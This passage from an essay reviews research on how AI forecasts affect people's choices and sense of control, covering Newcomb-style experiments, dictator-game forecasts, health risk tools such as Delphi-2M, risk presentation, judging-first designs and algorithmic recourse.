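Philosophers still disagree about which reasoning is right. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) traces the conflict to different assumptions about how the choice and prediction are connected. Someone who trusts the predictor enough therefore has a defensible argument for giving up the dollar, and Naito and Shirado do not call that choice irrational.

### How many people gave it up

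The first two studies compared the AI with a random device that supposedly decided what went into box B. In the third, participants read three stories with the same structure and no money at stake. In one story, a company has predicted whether a job candidate will interview elsewhere and has already used that prediction to decide whether to make an offer. The candidate must then accept or decline an interview with another firm.

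| Study | Gave up the sure gain with an AI predictor | Gave it up in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (200 people) | 41% | 26% (random wheel) |
| 2 (601 people), AI label only | 45% | 15% (random generator) |
| 2, after a chat with the AI | 42% | 15% (random generator, after practice draws) |
| 3 (303 people), stories | 27% | 11% (no prediction) |

Pooling the first two studies, Naito and Shirado found that the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (interval 2.45 to 4.70) compared with the random device. The ratio between the shares of people who gave it up was smaller, at about 2.4, with about 43% doing so with the AI and 18% with the random device.

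In Study 2, people who chatted with a chatbot gave up the dollar about as often as people who only read that an AI had made a prediction, even though the chat should have made the prediction seem much more personal. Over eight exchanges, the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.1, asked people about an expensive purchase and their attitude to luck. It was instructed to finish by describing their personality and telling them that it knew what they would do next.

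The effect also occurs when the predictor is human. In the stories, people gave up the sure gain in 37% of cases when the predictor was a human expert, such as an experienced personnel manager, which was significantly more often than with an AI. Some participants said they distrusted AI or preferred people to make such decisions.

### Why they gave it up

Some people took only box B even when a random device had filled it, which neither line of reasoning supports. They may have misread the instructions or felt like gambling. The effect of the AI is therefore the increase in people taking only box B compared with the random condition. That increase was 15 percentage points in Study 1 and 27 to 30 in Study 2. Naito and Shirado summarize their results by saying that over 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour, but that figure includes people who would have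 left the dollar behind anyway.

The same problem affects the paper's estimate that people's choices cut their earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%. Across the first two studies, 42.9% of the people with an AI predictor gave up a dollar, so the average loss was $0.429 per person. That is 10.7% of the $4 people get for taking both boxes if the AI always predicts "only box B", and 42.9% of the $1 they get if it always predicts "both boxes". Both figures use a baseline in which everyone takes both boxes. Counting only the excess over the random conditions, about 25 percentage points, the loss would be roughly 6% to 25%. Taking only box B also lost people money only because the AI in these studies made no real predictions. With a highly accurate predictor, people would usually have earned $3 by taking only box B and $1 by taking both.

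Participants who gave up the dollar did not seem to trust the AI enough to justify that choice, even by evidential reasoning. In Study 2, participants estimated how often the AI would correctly predict their choice. Nobody had told them how accurate it was, and their average estimate was about 62%. At that accuracy, taking only box B is worth $1.86 on average, and taking both boxes is worth $2.14. People who gave up the dollar did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than people who kept it.

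Naito and Shirado's explanation is that the AI also made people link their choice more closely to the prediction. Their statistical model, in which people mix causal and evidential reasoning, described the choices better than a model with causal reasoning alone. But the researchers estimated only an 83% probability that people leaned more towards evidential reasoning with the AI than with the random device, which they accept is not decisive.

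Participants may have taken only box B for reasons other than deference to the AI. Some expected the AI to see them as cautious and predict that they would take both boxes, so they took only box B. If they were right about the AI, box B was empty and they got nothing. That is closer to reactance, or to a confused attempt to outwit the AI, than to deference. Others may have suspected that the website filled box B after seeing their choice. They would then have had a good reason to take only box B when the predictor was an AI, but not when a random device filled it, so the comparison with the random device can't rule this out.

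Study 4 tested whether the effect persists with experience by having 201 people play five rounds, with feedback after each. For about half of them, the AI predicted "both boxes" every time, so box B was always empty. The share of this group who took only box B fell from roughly half in the first round to 31% in the last. That was still about twice the 15% in Study 2's random condition, and Naito and Shirado conclude that the AI's influence persisted through repeated failures.

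But the AI failed repeatedly only for people who kept taking box B alone, and anyone who took both boxes every time saw five correct predictions. The 15% also comes from people who played once, and nobody played five rounds with a random device. Participants did not know that the AI's predictions would never change, so they might have hoped that leaving the dollar behind a few times would get it to predict that they would take only box B. That is ordinary causal reasoning, though it makes no sense in the last round for someone who knows it is the last. Leaving the dollar behind once also cost only 20 cents, because the bonus was the average over all five rounds.

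None of the four studies measured the sense of agency or perceived control. Beliefs about free will and determinism were unrelated to people's choices, but people who knew more about AI or were more willing to take risks gave up the dollar more often. Naito and Shirado suggest that people's experience of agency may come to reflect the prediction as well as their own intentions, but they did not test this.

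Taking only box B does not look like fatalism. A fatalist should take both boxes, because she thinks the contents of box B are settled whatever she does. Someone who takes only box B in the hope of finding $3 acts almost as if her choice could still affect what is in it. One participant wrote that the AI "completely changed my strategy", explaining that they usually took the safe option but now saw a way to earn more. This person had thought about the problem and made a decision, so they were not passive in the sense used here.

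It could still leave people worse off outside the laboratory. In another of the stories, a phone company has already decided who will get a discounted plan, based on a prediction of who uses little data. The customer can then claim a free data coupon or turn it down. Turning it down gains the customer nothing because it can't change the decision, whereas borrowers who go without things to protect a credit score can at least affect the score.

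### Seeing the forecast before choosing

Naito and Shirado's participants never saw the prediction before they chose, whereas Dana's assistant shows her its guess. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) tested Dana's situation with a model that made real predictions. Their 754 online participants, from the United States and Britain, played the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and another has to accept the division. Each participant decided how many of 200 points, worth £2 in total, to send to a stranger. A random draw then determined whose decision counted.

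The researchers had trained the model on about 15,700 decisions from earlier experiments. It predicted whether a person would send 0 to 50, 51 to 100, or 101 to 200 points, based on their answers to questions about things such as age, education and religion. One group saw their forecast before deciding. A second group knew that the model existed but did not see a forecast. For a third group, a "human expert" had decided beforehand whether participants would see a forecast.

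People who saw the model's forecast sent 31.5% of their points on average, compared with 35.8% among those who saw none. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about 9 pence. Gorny and colleagues had expected people to move away from the forecast. In their theory, people like to believe they have free will, and defying a prediction helps them believe it. But people who saw a forecast were not significantly more likely to send an amount outside the predicted range. For most of them, the model had predicted a gift of 51 to 100 points, or roughly a quarter to a half, and the average gift stayed within that range but moved towards its lower end.

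This could be the "moral wiggle room" that Bauer and Gill described. Someone who had planned to split the money equally might read that she will send between 51 and 100 points and conclude that 60 is generous enough. Gorny and colleagues found no significant differences between groups in what people considered appropriate or expected others to give, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But they asked how appropriate each of the three ranges was, so they could not have detected a change in opinion about amounts within the middle range.

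There was some sign of reactance. Among people who scored above average on a questionnaire about resisting influence, those who saw a forecast fell around 4 percentage points further below their predicted range. Those with lower scores showed no significant effect. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, so it needs confirmation. They also cite a 1975 experiment which suggests that reactance to forecasts, if it is real, predates modern AI. People chose between card designs after hearing that a personality test had predicted their choices, and they went against the predictions more often when they believed the test was at least moderately accurate.

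The forecasts were less personal than participants probably supposed. The model put 710 of the 754 people in the middle range, so nearly everyone who saw a forecast saw the same one. When tested on past decisions, the model was right about 62% of the time. Roughly 70% of those decisions fell in the middle range, so always guessing that range would apparently have done better. Participants read that the model was about 85% more accurate than a random guess. This is true if a random guess is right a third of the time, but participants could easily have misread it to mean that the model was right 85% of the time. Gorny and colleagues think that more accurate and more precise forecasts would have larger effects, which is plausible, but they didn't test it here.

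Human oversight did not change how people responded to the forecast. When the expert had approved the model, participants sent about as little as those who got the forecast directly from the model. When the expert had rejected the model and participants saw no forecast, they sent even less, about 29%. Something other than the forecast must explain this, possibly annoyance at having something withheld. This group was also small, and the amount it sent did not differ significantly from the amount sent by participants whose expert had approved the model.

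The "experts" in the experiment were three members of the public who used AI tools at least weekly. They tried the model and decided whether to make it available, but they didn't review any participant's forecast. Regulators who require human oversight usually mean something more thorough. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether Dana would feel better about a loan decision that a bank employee had checked.

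Gorny and colleagues asked about locus of control and belief in free will after people had made their decisions. They could have tested whether seeing a forecast lowered either one, but in the paper they use the answers only as control variables. So this experiment too shows a small change in behaviour and leaves open whether anyone felt less free.

### Whether people believe AI more than a horoscope

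An AI forecast might have more influence simply because people find it more credible. *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) compared invented forecasts that 238 participants believed came from astrology, their personality results and an AI model. Participants first gave their birth details, took a short personality test and played an investment game with virtual money. Each then read one forecast from each supposed source about how they would invest in future. A random half received favourable forecasts (rational decisions, above-average returns) and the other half unfavourable ones (impulsive decisions, below-average returns).

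Participants rated how convincing and accurate each forecast was on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated forecasts labeled as AI predictions about the same as those attributed to a personality test (a difference of 0.07 points, interval −0.18 to 0.32) and 0.66 points higher than those attributed to astrology (0.39 to 0.93).

Scores depended more on whether a forecast was favourable than on its source. Unfavourable forecasts scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones (0.85 to 1.53), regardless of the source. People seem to have found mainly the favourable forecasts convincing, although Lee and colleagues say this of the forecasts in general. In the statistical model's reference group, women with a bachelor's degree, a favourable AI forecast scored 5.10. Subtracting 1.19 gives 3.91 for an unfavourable one, just below the middle of the scale.

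If people also doubt unfavourable forecasts outside the laboratory, their doubt may protect them from discouragement. A person who rejects the claim that she is an impulsive investor has no reason to give up investing because of it. But she would dismiss an accurate warning too. The doubt may not be wishful thinking, since many participants may have had good reason to consider themselves fairly sensible with money.

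Belief in the astrological forecast correlated with belief in the AI one, but this is weak evidence for Lee and colleagues' interpretation that belief in AI is partly superstitious. The three forecasts had different opening lines and then made almost identical claims about the same person. Someone who thinks of herself as rational with money will agree with all three, whatever she thinks of astrology. The Barnum effect would also raise all three ratings, and some people give high ratings to everything. The researchers acknowledge this last kind of problem, which psychologists call common method bias.

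A separate questionnaire on paranormal beliefs gives slightly better evidence. People who scored 40 points higher on its 15-to-105 scale rated the AI forecast about 0.8 points higher. Scores on tests of analytical thinking made no significant difference. But participants filled in these questionnaires after rating the forecasts, and the study didn't record how much control they felt or whether they would have invested differently.

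### AI tools that forecast people's lives

The experiments so far used invented forecasts or a simple model of a small decision, but AI tools can now forecast much more important things. Researchers in Britain, Germany and Denmark developed Delphi-2M, which uses a person's medical history to estimate their risk of more than 1,200 conditions over the following decade or longer, according to CORDIS's *What comes next for your health and when*. It also uses age, sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. Scientific American's *New AI Tool Predicts Which of 1,000 Diseases Someone May Develop* reports that the developers trained it on data from 400,000 people in the UK Biobank, a long-term health study. For most diseases, it was at least as accurate as existing models that predict only one. It works best for conditions that progress in a regular way, such as some cancers, and is less reliable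 for mental illness and pregnancy.

If Dana received such a forecast, she would learn of hundreds of risks at once. She could do something about some of them and very little about others. To apply the effort model, she would need a p1 for each.

Patients do not yet receive these forecasts in ordinary care. Tomas Fitzgerald, one of Delphi-2M's developers, told Diagnostics World News (2025) that the model might need another five years of testing before clinics could use it. He expects it to serve first as an early warning system for clinicians, in which case doctors would decide what to tell patients. Foresight, a British model that predicts health events from de-identified patient records, was still a pilot restricted to Covid-related research when UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* described it. Nobody appears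 to have measured whether people feel more or less in control after seeing a forecast from either model.

At least one trial of an AI health coach has measured something close to perceived control. The review *Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health* describes a trial by Persell and colleagues in which 333 American adults with uncontrolled high blood pressure received either an AI coaching app or a plain tracking app with a home monitor. After six months, people with the AI coach were significantly more confident that they could control their blood pressure than those with the plain app. Their systolic pressure was 2 points lower (confidence interval −4.9 to 0.8) and they reported 27 more minutes of exercise a week (−5.4 to 58.8), but neither difference was statistically significant.

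Confidence rose and activity certainly didn't fall by much, which is the opposite of what someone worried about passivity would expect. However, the app coached people and did not mainly forecast their future. Their confidence may also have risen more than their actual control. If blood pressure hardly changed, some of them may have been more confident than their results justified.

AI coaches also don't seem to make people less active than human coaches do. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* summarizes a trial by Mathioudakis and colleagues in which 368 people joined a diabetes prevention programme led by either an AI or a human coach. About 12% of each group reached a combined target for weight loss and exercise, although more people completed the AI programme (64% against 50%). The trial had no group without a coach, so it can't show how people would have done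 alone. In a less rigorous study in the same review, AI-personalized messages did no more for people's weight or exercise than standard ones.

Studies of AI coaches are more relevant to agency, but they still don't measure people's sense of it. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach* analyzes 4,352 messages exchanged over one week between 38 students and an AI well-being coach. Nearly a third of what the students wrote involved agency or autonomy, but people can talk about their choices whether they feel more or less in charge of them. *The Effects of AI-Guided Exercise and a Smart Ring on Arterial Stiffness* is the protocol for a trial that gives one randomized group the AI coach in Oura's smart ring and withholds it from the others. This design could reveal an effect on perceived control if the researchers asked about it, but the trial is mainly about arterial health.

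Research on AI in general has produced conflicting findings about agency. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), chatbot users most often reported a stronger sense of agency, meaning that they felt better able to shape their lives according to their own goals. However, people who felt less agency may have already stopped using chatbots. *Losing Control!* (Finze, Trapp and Haug, 2024) reports a pilot study in which people's sense of agency fell when scenarios made them aware that AI could manipulate them. Neither study concerned forecasts, but together they suggest that an AI's apparent purpose matters. Dana might feel differently about the guess about her flat if she learned that a letting agent had paid for it.

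Asking users how they feel about an AI may also fail to reveal its influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI that adapted to people's personal context changed their decisions, yet they rated it no better or worse than other participants did. Recognizing that the AI was using personal information did not seem to help them resist it. The AI in this study was helping people make a decision, and a forecast may work differently. But if forecasts have the same effect, Dana could rent the flat her assistant named and sincerely report that the guess made no difference.

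One recent trial measured perceived control in connection with AI, although it used no AI. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen (2026), in *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, randomly assigned 120 patients awaiting surgery in Türkiye to one of two five-to-seven-minute conversations with a nurse. In one, the nurse explained that AI may support health professionals but doesn't replace them, that its information can be general or uncertain, and that the care team remains responsible for decisions. In the other, the nurse discussed routine preparation for surgery. Patients who heard about AI then reported more perceived control (25.8 against 22.6, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations) and less anxiety.

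That is a very large effect for a short talk about a technology that wasn't being used on these patients. The nurses and patients knew which conversation they were having, and patients answered the questions right afterwards, so some may have given the answers they thought the nurses wanted. Perceived control here also meant understanding what was happening and feeling able to ask questions, since nobody expected patients to direct their own surgery. A patient with an AI forecast of her diabetes risk would need that too, but she would also need to know whether changing her habits could lower that risk.

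## How can a prediction be presented so that people still act?

Suppose an app tells Dana only that she has a "38% risk of diabetes". In the effort model, the number gives her something like p0, her risk if she changes nothing, but she must guess p1, her risk if she acts. The wording around the number can influence that guess. Timing may matter too, because someone who sees a number first may never form her own view.

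### Teaching that the outcome can change

In *Blue Genes?*, an educational video restored the confidence of people who believed they had a gene for depression. Kaya and colleagues describe two related studies of people with symptoms of depression. In the first, participants watched a video explaining that the activity of genes involved in depression can change, then used what they had learned to write a letter to an imaginary depressed person. The lesson made them less hopeless and more optimistic about recovering. Its largest effect was on their confidence that they could manage future episodes. It explained about 14% of the variation between people in that confidence, and about 3% of the variation in how long they expected their symptoms to last.

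In the second study, Lebowitz and Ahn tested whether the benefit lasted. Participants watched a similar video, rated how well they could manage their negative moods, and answered the same questions six weeks later. If the study compared two groups of equal size, the statistics imply that the video raised this confidence by about 0.47 standard deviations at first and 0.42 after six weeks, and that it lowered pessimism about how long the depression would last by about 0.31 at first and 0.25 after six weeks.

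The effect lasted unusually long for a short video, but only about 250 of the roughly 450 original participants seem to have answered the second time, and those who found the video helpful may have been more likely to return. The studies also measured what people expected of themselves, not whether they sought treatment or recovered sooner.

A lesson on the biology of depression also has to teach people that effort works. According to *Emphasizing Controllability over Biological Processes Underlying Depression* (2023), people tend to think that effort can't control biological processes, so they see psychotherapy as a poor match for a biological problem. By the same reasoning, Dana might trust a pill, but not a daily walk, to reduce a genetic risk of diabetes.

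An AI tool could easily show such a lesson beside a forecast. It is less certain that the lesson would work for other conditions, and *Biology, Society, or Choice* recommends research on this. Belief in exercise rose during the Fenland trial, which is encouraging, but every group received the advice, so the trial can't show that the advice caused the rise. The lesson is also appropriate only where it is true, and it would mislead someone with the gene for Huntington's disease.

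Encouragement can also lead people to blame themselves. If Dana hears that diabetes is preventable and then develops it, she may conclude that it was her fault. The depression research gives some reason for concern. In interviews that Kaya and colleagues summarize, patients felt less ashamed once they had a biological explanation, because it meant their condition did not come from a personal failing. A message that stresses control could take that relief away.

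But a prediction can be presented without making people feel helpless or guilty. PsyPost's *Reimagining depression as an alarm bell rather than a broken brain* reports an experiment in which describing the biology of depression as a signal of unmet needs, rather than as a defect, made people more optimistic and gave them a stronger sense of agency. Similarly, Dana could be told that she did not choose her genes and that exercise would still lower her risk of diabetes. She should also be told that some people who exercise get diabetes anyway, which is easier to convey with numbers.

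### Forecasts with and without a change

A conditional forecast gives two figures, one for "if you continue" and one for "if you change". Suppose Dana's app shows a ten-year diabetes risk of 38% if she changes nothing and 25% if she starts exercising regularly (the second figure is invented). She can see the reduction of 13 percentage points instead of having to guess it. She also has less reason to blame herself if she exercises and still develops diabetes, because a quarter of the people who make the change will.

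Verbal labels can hide this gain. In their Finnish trial, Halmesvaara and colleagues described a ten-year diabetes risk above 20% as "very high". On that scale, Dana could cut her risk by a third through exercise and still be labeled "very high" risk.

The case for conditional forecasts here rests on the effort model, which also implies that they won't always increase effort. If Dana's risk were low, the second figure would show her that she had little to gain from exercise. Conditional forecasts should therefore help people match their effort to its benefit. A trial could test this by showing everyone an accurate first figure, showing a random half the second as well, and measuring how much people believe exercise helps and how much they exercise.

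The second figure is also much harder for an AI developer to produce. Active people may get diabetes less often in the medical records used to train a model, but they may also be younger, richer or healthier to begin with. If the developer changes "inactive" to "active" in Dana's data and runs the model again, the new figure reflects the risk among people who are already active, which may differ from Dana's risk if she became active. A trustworthy p1 needs evidence about the effects of exercise, preferably from randomized trials.

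It also matters whose results the figure describes. People who complete a year-long programme do better on average than the whole group that started it, partly because the least healthy or most discouraged may drop out. A figure for everyone who starts is less impressive, but it is closer to what Dana can expect when she signs up, and it makes her less likely to feel she has failed if she misses some sessions.

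### Absolute risk and uncertainty

Absolute risk is the chance that something will happen to a person within a stated period, while relative risk compares that chance with someone else's. "Twice the average risk" could mean 2% instead of 1%, or 38% instead of 19%. If exercise halves Dana's risk, it lowers it by one percentage point in the first case and 19 in the second, so she can't judge from the relative figure alone whether exercise is worth the effort. She also needs to know whether a figure like 38% covers ten years or a lifetime.

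*The development and evaluation of polygenic risk score reports* (2025) reviewed 13 studies of how people understand polygenic risk scores or prefer to see them presented. The studies supported giving absolute risk and avoiding stigmatizing colours. Participants' understanding of the reports varied between studies, and the review concludes that a report format tested on patients and professionals is still needed. The review covered only preferences and understanding, so it can't show that people who receive clearer reports do more about their risk.

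Elaborate graphics can make a prediction harder to understand. For *Development and pilot testing of a prostate cancer polygenic risk report*, a genetic counsellor and a student interviewed people as they went through a draft report on a shared screen. Participants liked simple pictures but often misread bell curves and graphs of risk by age. They also wanted clearer guidance on what to do next, suggesting that a well-presented number was not enough for them.

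Dana's 38% is uncertain in two ways. Even if the figure is right, nobody knows whether she will develop diabetes. The figure may also be wrong, because the model's data was too limited or included few people like her. "38 out of 100 people" conveys the first kind of uncertainty, and a range such as "30 to 46" conveys the second. *Clinical Application Polygenic Risk Scores* (2023), a statement for medical geneticists, explains that a polygenic score is a statistical prediction, not a diagnosis.

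People may need reminding that a prediction can be wrong, because an exact figure looks authoritative. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* argues that an output such as "AI content: 87%" seems precise even to teachers who know that detection tools make mistakes, and that it may anchor their judgement before they have read the essay properly.

A plain warning that the AI can be wrong can help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with advice from an AI that was consistently wrong about one kind of sample, then classified more on their own. The warning made them less likely to keep making the AI's mistake. But these participants could check the advice against the samples, while Dana can't yet check the 38% against what happens to her. A warning might make her suitably cautious about the number or give her an excuse to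 ignore it.

### Asking for a person's own judgement first

A tool can also ask people what they think before it shows them a number. This is a "cognitive forcing function", a term from medicine for steps that interrupt quick decisions to make people think, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such functions on AI advice. Their 199 participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time suggested what to replace. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, others had to click to see the suggestion, and others had to wait 30 seconds for it.

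When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in the three forcing conditions followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion at once. People in the forcing conditions found the right ingredient 27% of the time rather than 8%, but people with no AI found it 49% of the time. The three conditions did not differ significantly from one another, so *To Trust or to Think* doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

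Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested the effect of deciding first by itself. Trainee teachers in China read classroom scenarios and chose a plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a pupil seldom spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading advice treated the pupil's silence as a lack of engagement. About half of the 148 people analysed who received AI advice recorded their own answer before seeing the advice.

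| AI advice | Correct after judging first | Correct after seeing the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Good | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging first made no significant difference when the advice was good, although the study was too small to rule out a modest loss. Half of the advice was misleading, far more than most people would tolerate in a product. If only 7.5% had been misleading, the same figures would imply an average gain of about 0.3 percentage points from judging first.

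Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 86 people judged some pairs alone first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They did no better overall than when they saw its answer from the start. Once they had committed to an answer, they were wary of the AI, and they kept their own wrong answer in about 41% of the cases where it correctly contradicted them.

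Judging first can also hurt performance when people are in a hurry. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people write a reasoned decision based on a set of documents. Among people given ten minutes, those who could use a chatbot only in the last third of the time scored 1.86 on average, while those who could use it only in the first third scored 3.80. Among people given 30 minutes, those with late access scored higher (5.77 against 4.51), but the difference was not statistically significant.

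None of these tasks involved a forecast about a person. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment that did, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 participants' judgements of whether psychiatric patients would be violent. The designs failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had also found that such people benefited less on the full task, though they improved about as much as others at spotting the ingredient to remove.

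The technique probably suits Dana's watch better than her diabetes result. If she rated her readiness before the watch showed its score, she would have two independent readings to compare. She has much less to go on when she guesses her risk of diabetes, and her guess may only help the app identify which misconception to correct. If she makes her choice about the flat before the assistant reveals its guess, the guess can't influence her.

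These experiments mostly measured accuracy and agreement with the AI, so they don't show whether judging first makes people feel more in control. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), a study of people preparing for a negotiation, included questions about whether participants felt in control of the process, able to ignore the system's suggestions, or constrained by the system. Researchers could ask people who receive forecasts the same questions.

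Extra steps may annoy people. An expert interviewed for Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* says that consumers typically abandon products that demand mental effort, even when the effort improves their decisions. Buçinca's participants also tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected them from bad advice. But the average difference was small and not significant. On a five-point scale of whether they would like to use the system frequently, the forcing designs scored 3.62 and the simpler ones 3.78. This was a paid session of about 15 minutes, though, and people may tire of a question they have to answer every morning. A watch could ask for a single tap, and only on days when Dana has planned hard exercise.

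### Letting people decline or wait

Some people would rather not have the forecast. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine recognises a right not to know, so doctors should respect a patient's wish not to receive information about her health. Apps raise the same issue when they show users a forecast they didn't request.

The case for the right to decline a forecast is strongest when p0 and p1 are equal, because the forecast then can't help the person reduce her risk. She may still want it for planning her life, and only she can weigh that against the distress. She may also have practical reasons to decline. In a study of genetic testing for depression that Kaya and colleagues review, 73% of test-takers worried that a high-risk result could lead insurers to discriminate against them, and 72% worried that employers would.

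The main argument against letting people decline a result is that ignorance can be dangerous. A man who never collects a positive HIV result goes without treatment and may infect his partner. Research on credit scores suggests that people may also be most tempted to avoid information when they most need it. And someone who declines a result doesn't know what she is declining, so her choice may not be well informed.

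In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's answer, and did so in only 26.5% of trials. They were about as accurate as when they always saw it. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but missed some of its correct advice. The stakes were very low because they were only judging pairs of photographs, and missing a warning about a disease could do much more harm.

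One compromise is to separate the number from the advice. Dana could decline her diabetes score and still receive an invitation to a prevention programme or a blood test. She could also choose a date for the app to ask again whether she wants the score, which might suit someone who is awaiting exams or grieving. The app must offer everyone the same choices in the same words, because urging only high-risk users to open their results would reveal their risk.

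An option such as "tell me only if I need to act" has a similar weakness, because people will interpret silence as good news. A low polygenic score doesn't rule out disease, so the app would have to tell users that hearing nothing doesn't rule it out either. When other people act on a prediction, as lenders do with a credit score, a right not to know protects only the person's peace of mind.

### Rewriting a bare forecast

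Here is how the app might replace "You have a 38% risk of diabetes". The first screen would appear before the result:

> Out of 100 people like you, how many do you think will develop type 2 diabetes in the next ten years? You can see our estimate now, pick a later date to see it, or skip it. We can help you with prevention whichever you choose.

If Dana chose to continue, she would read:

> Out of 100 people with results like yours, we expect about 38 to develop type 2 diabetes within ten years if they carry on as they are. If all 100 started our exercise and diet programme, we would expect about 25 to. Both figures could be several points too high or too low, and nobody can tell which people will be affected. Your genes are part of this estimate. You did not choose them, and they do not stop exercise from helping. A coach can help you plan your first week.

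| Change | Purpose | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that exercise helps despite the genes | Raise response efficacy | Trials for depression, which measured beliefs; inference for diabetes |
| Offering a coach | Raise self-efficacy and make the change easier | Trials of personalized counselling, which worked about as well without genetic results |
| Asking for her own estimate first | Reduce deference to the number | Trials on other tasks, with mixed results; inference for disease risk |
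| Giving figures with and without the programme | Show what effort would gain | Inference from the effort model |
| "38 out of 100 within ten years" | Make the risk understandable | Studies of understanding and preference; inference for behaviour |
| Admitting that the figures may be wrong | Discourage false certainty | Inference, with some support from the trial of warnings about AI errors |
| "You did not choose them" | Prevent self-blame | Inference from interviews about depression |
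| Letting her wait or skip the result | Respect her wish not to know | An ethical argument; inference for health |

The new version is much longer, and people in the prostate cancer pilot complained about dense text. The app could show the two figures first and put the rest behind a link, but then some readers would miss the sentence about genes, which has the best experimental support in the message. I would keep that sentence next to the figures and put the margin of error behind the link.

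## What should a predictive tool let people do about its forecast?

If a forecast about Dana is based on someone else's blood test, or a bank would refuse her whatever she did, she needs a system that lets her correct its facts, dispute its result or find a way to change that result. Rewording the forecast could not help her in either case.

*Towards Realistic Models of Change*, a 2026 thesis, distinguishes between explaining why a loan applicant was rejected and showing how the applicant could improve their chances next time. The legal right to reasons mainly covers the explanation. Researchers call the second algorithmic recourse, meaning a set of changes within the applicant's power that would turn an unfavourable model output into a favourable one.

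### The cheapest change that works

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turn the second question into a calculation. Let x be the facts a model has about a person, and let f(x) be its output, which is +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. An action a is a list of changes to those facts. A computer searches for the action with the lowest cost to the person that satisfies

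f(x + a) = +1

It considers only changes the person can make. She can't become younger, for example, and she can gain a doctorate but not lose one.

Suppose Dana's bank scores applicants on just two facts. It gives 2 points for every $1,000 of savings, deducts 30 if the applicant has ever defaulted on a loan, and approves anyone with at least 40. Dana has $28,000 and a default from six years ago, so she scores 56 − 30 = 26.

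| Change | Score | Can Dana do it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | – | Refused |
| Erase the default | 56 | No | – |
| Save $5,000 more | 36 | Yes | Refused |
| Save $7,000 more | 40 | Yes | Approved |
| Save $10,000 more | 46 | Yes | Approved, at a higher cost than necessary |

Her recourse is to save another $7,000. But if the bank ignored savings above $30,000, her score could never exceed 30, and the search would prove that she has no recourse under the model.

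Ustun and colleagues found a similar problem when they audited credit models trained on data from 30,000 people. Some versions left some people with no way to get approved, although other versions that were about equally accurate gave everyone a way. The problem came from using whether a person had *ever* defaulted, and the researchers suggest using whether the person has *recently* defaulted instead. If Dana's bank counted only defaults from the past five years, she would score 56 and get her loan immediately.

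The choice of training data can also reduce people's control. In another test, the researchers trained one model on people of all ages and another without anyone under 35. The median young adult needed to move at least 14 percentile points on some fact to get approved by the first model, and 66 by the second. A move of 66 points would take someone from the 20th percentile to the 86th.

Ustun and colleagues describe recourse as a precise notion of human agency. Recourse is a person's actual control over a model's output, which she may have without feeling in control.

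### Changing the score without changing the outcome

The basic calculation treats each fact as if it could change by itself. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show that this can make the advice more demanding than necessary. In their example, an applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The model approves her if her salary plus five times her balance reaches $225,000, so she is $25,000 short. If only one fact changes, she needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

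But suppose people like her save 30% of their salary. A $10,000 raise would then bring her salary to $85,000 and add $3,000 to her balance, making it $28,000. Since $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 is exactly $225,000, a raise of about 13% is enough, rather than the 33% in the simpler advice. Advice that ignores such links can also fail. For example, a model might show a benefit from moving a rice field to higher ground, but higher ground is colder, which could cancel the benefit.

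To work out these knock-on effects, a developer has to know which facts influence which others. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) notes that recommendations therefore require more assumptions than explanations do.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) object in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* that Karimi's method still aims only to change the model's output. They imagine a hospital that uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. An infected visitor with a cough could get in by taking cough drops, but she would still have Covid. They call a change in the model's output "acceptance" and a change in the real outcome "improvement", and argue that recourse should aim for improvement.

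Ustun's own results include doubtful advice of this kind. The changes listed for one 28-year-old include opening a twelfth line of credit and using slightly more of the credit already available (36.63% instead of 35.89%). Neither change seems likely to make someone better at repaying a loan.

In health, such advice could be dangerous. Suppose Dana's diabetes model predicts a higher risk for people who take blood pressure tablets, because they tend to have other risk factors. Stopping her tablets would lower her predicted risk and could seriously harm her. If she changed a loan model's prediction, she would at least get the money, though perhaps also a debt she can't repay, but lowering her predicted diabetes risk gives her nothing if her actual risk stays the same.

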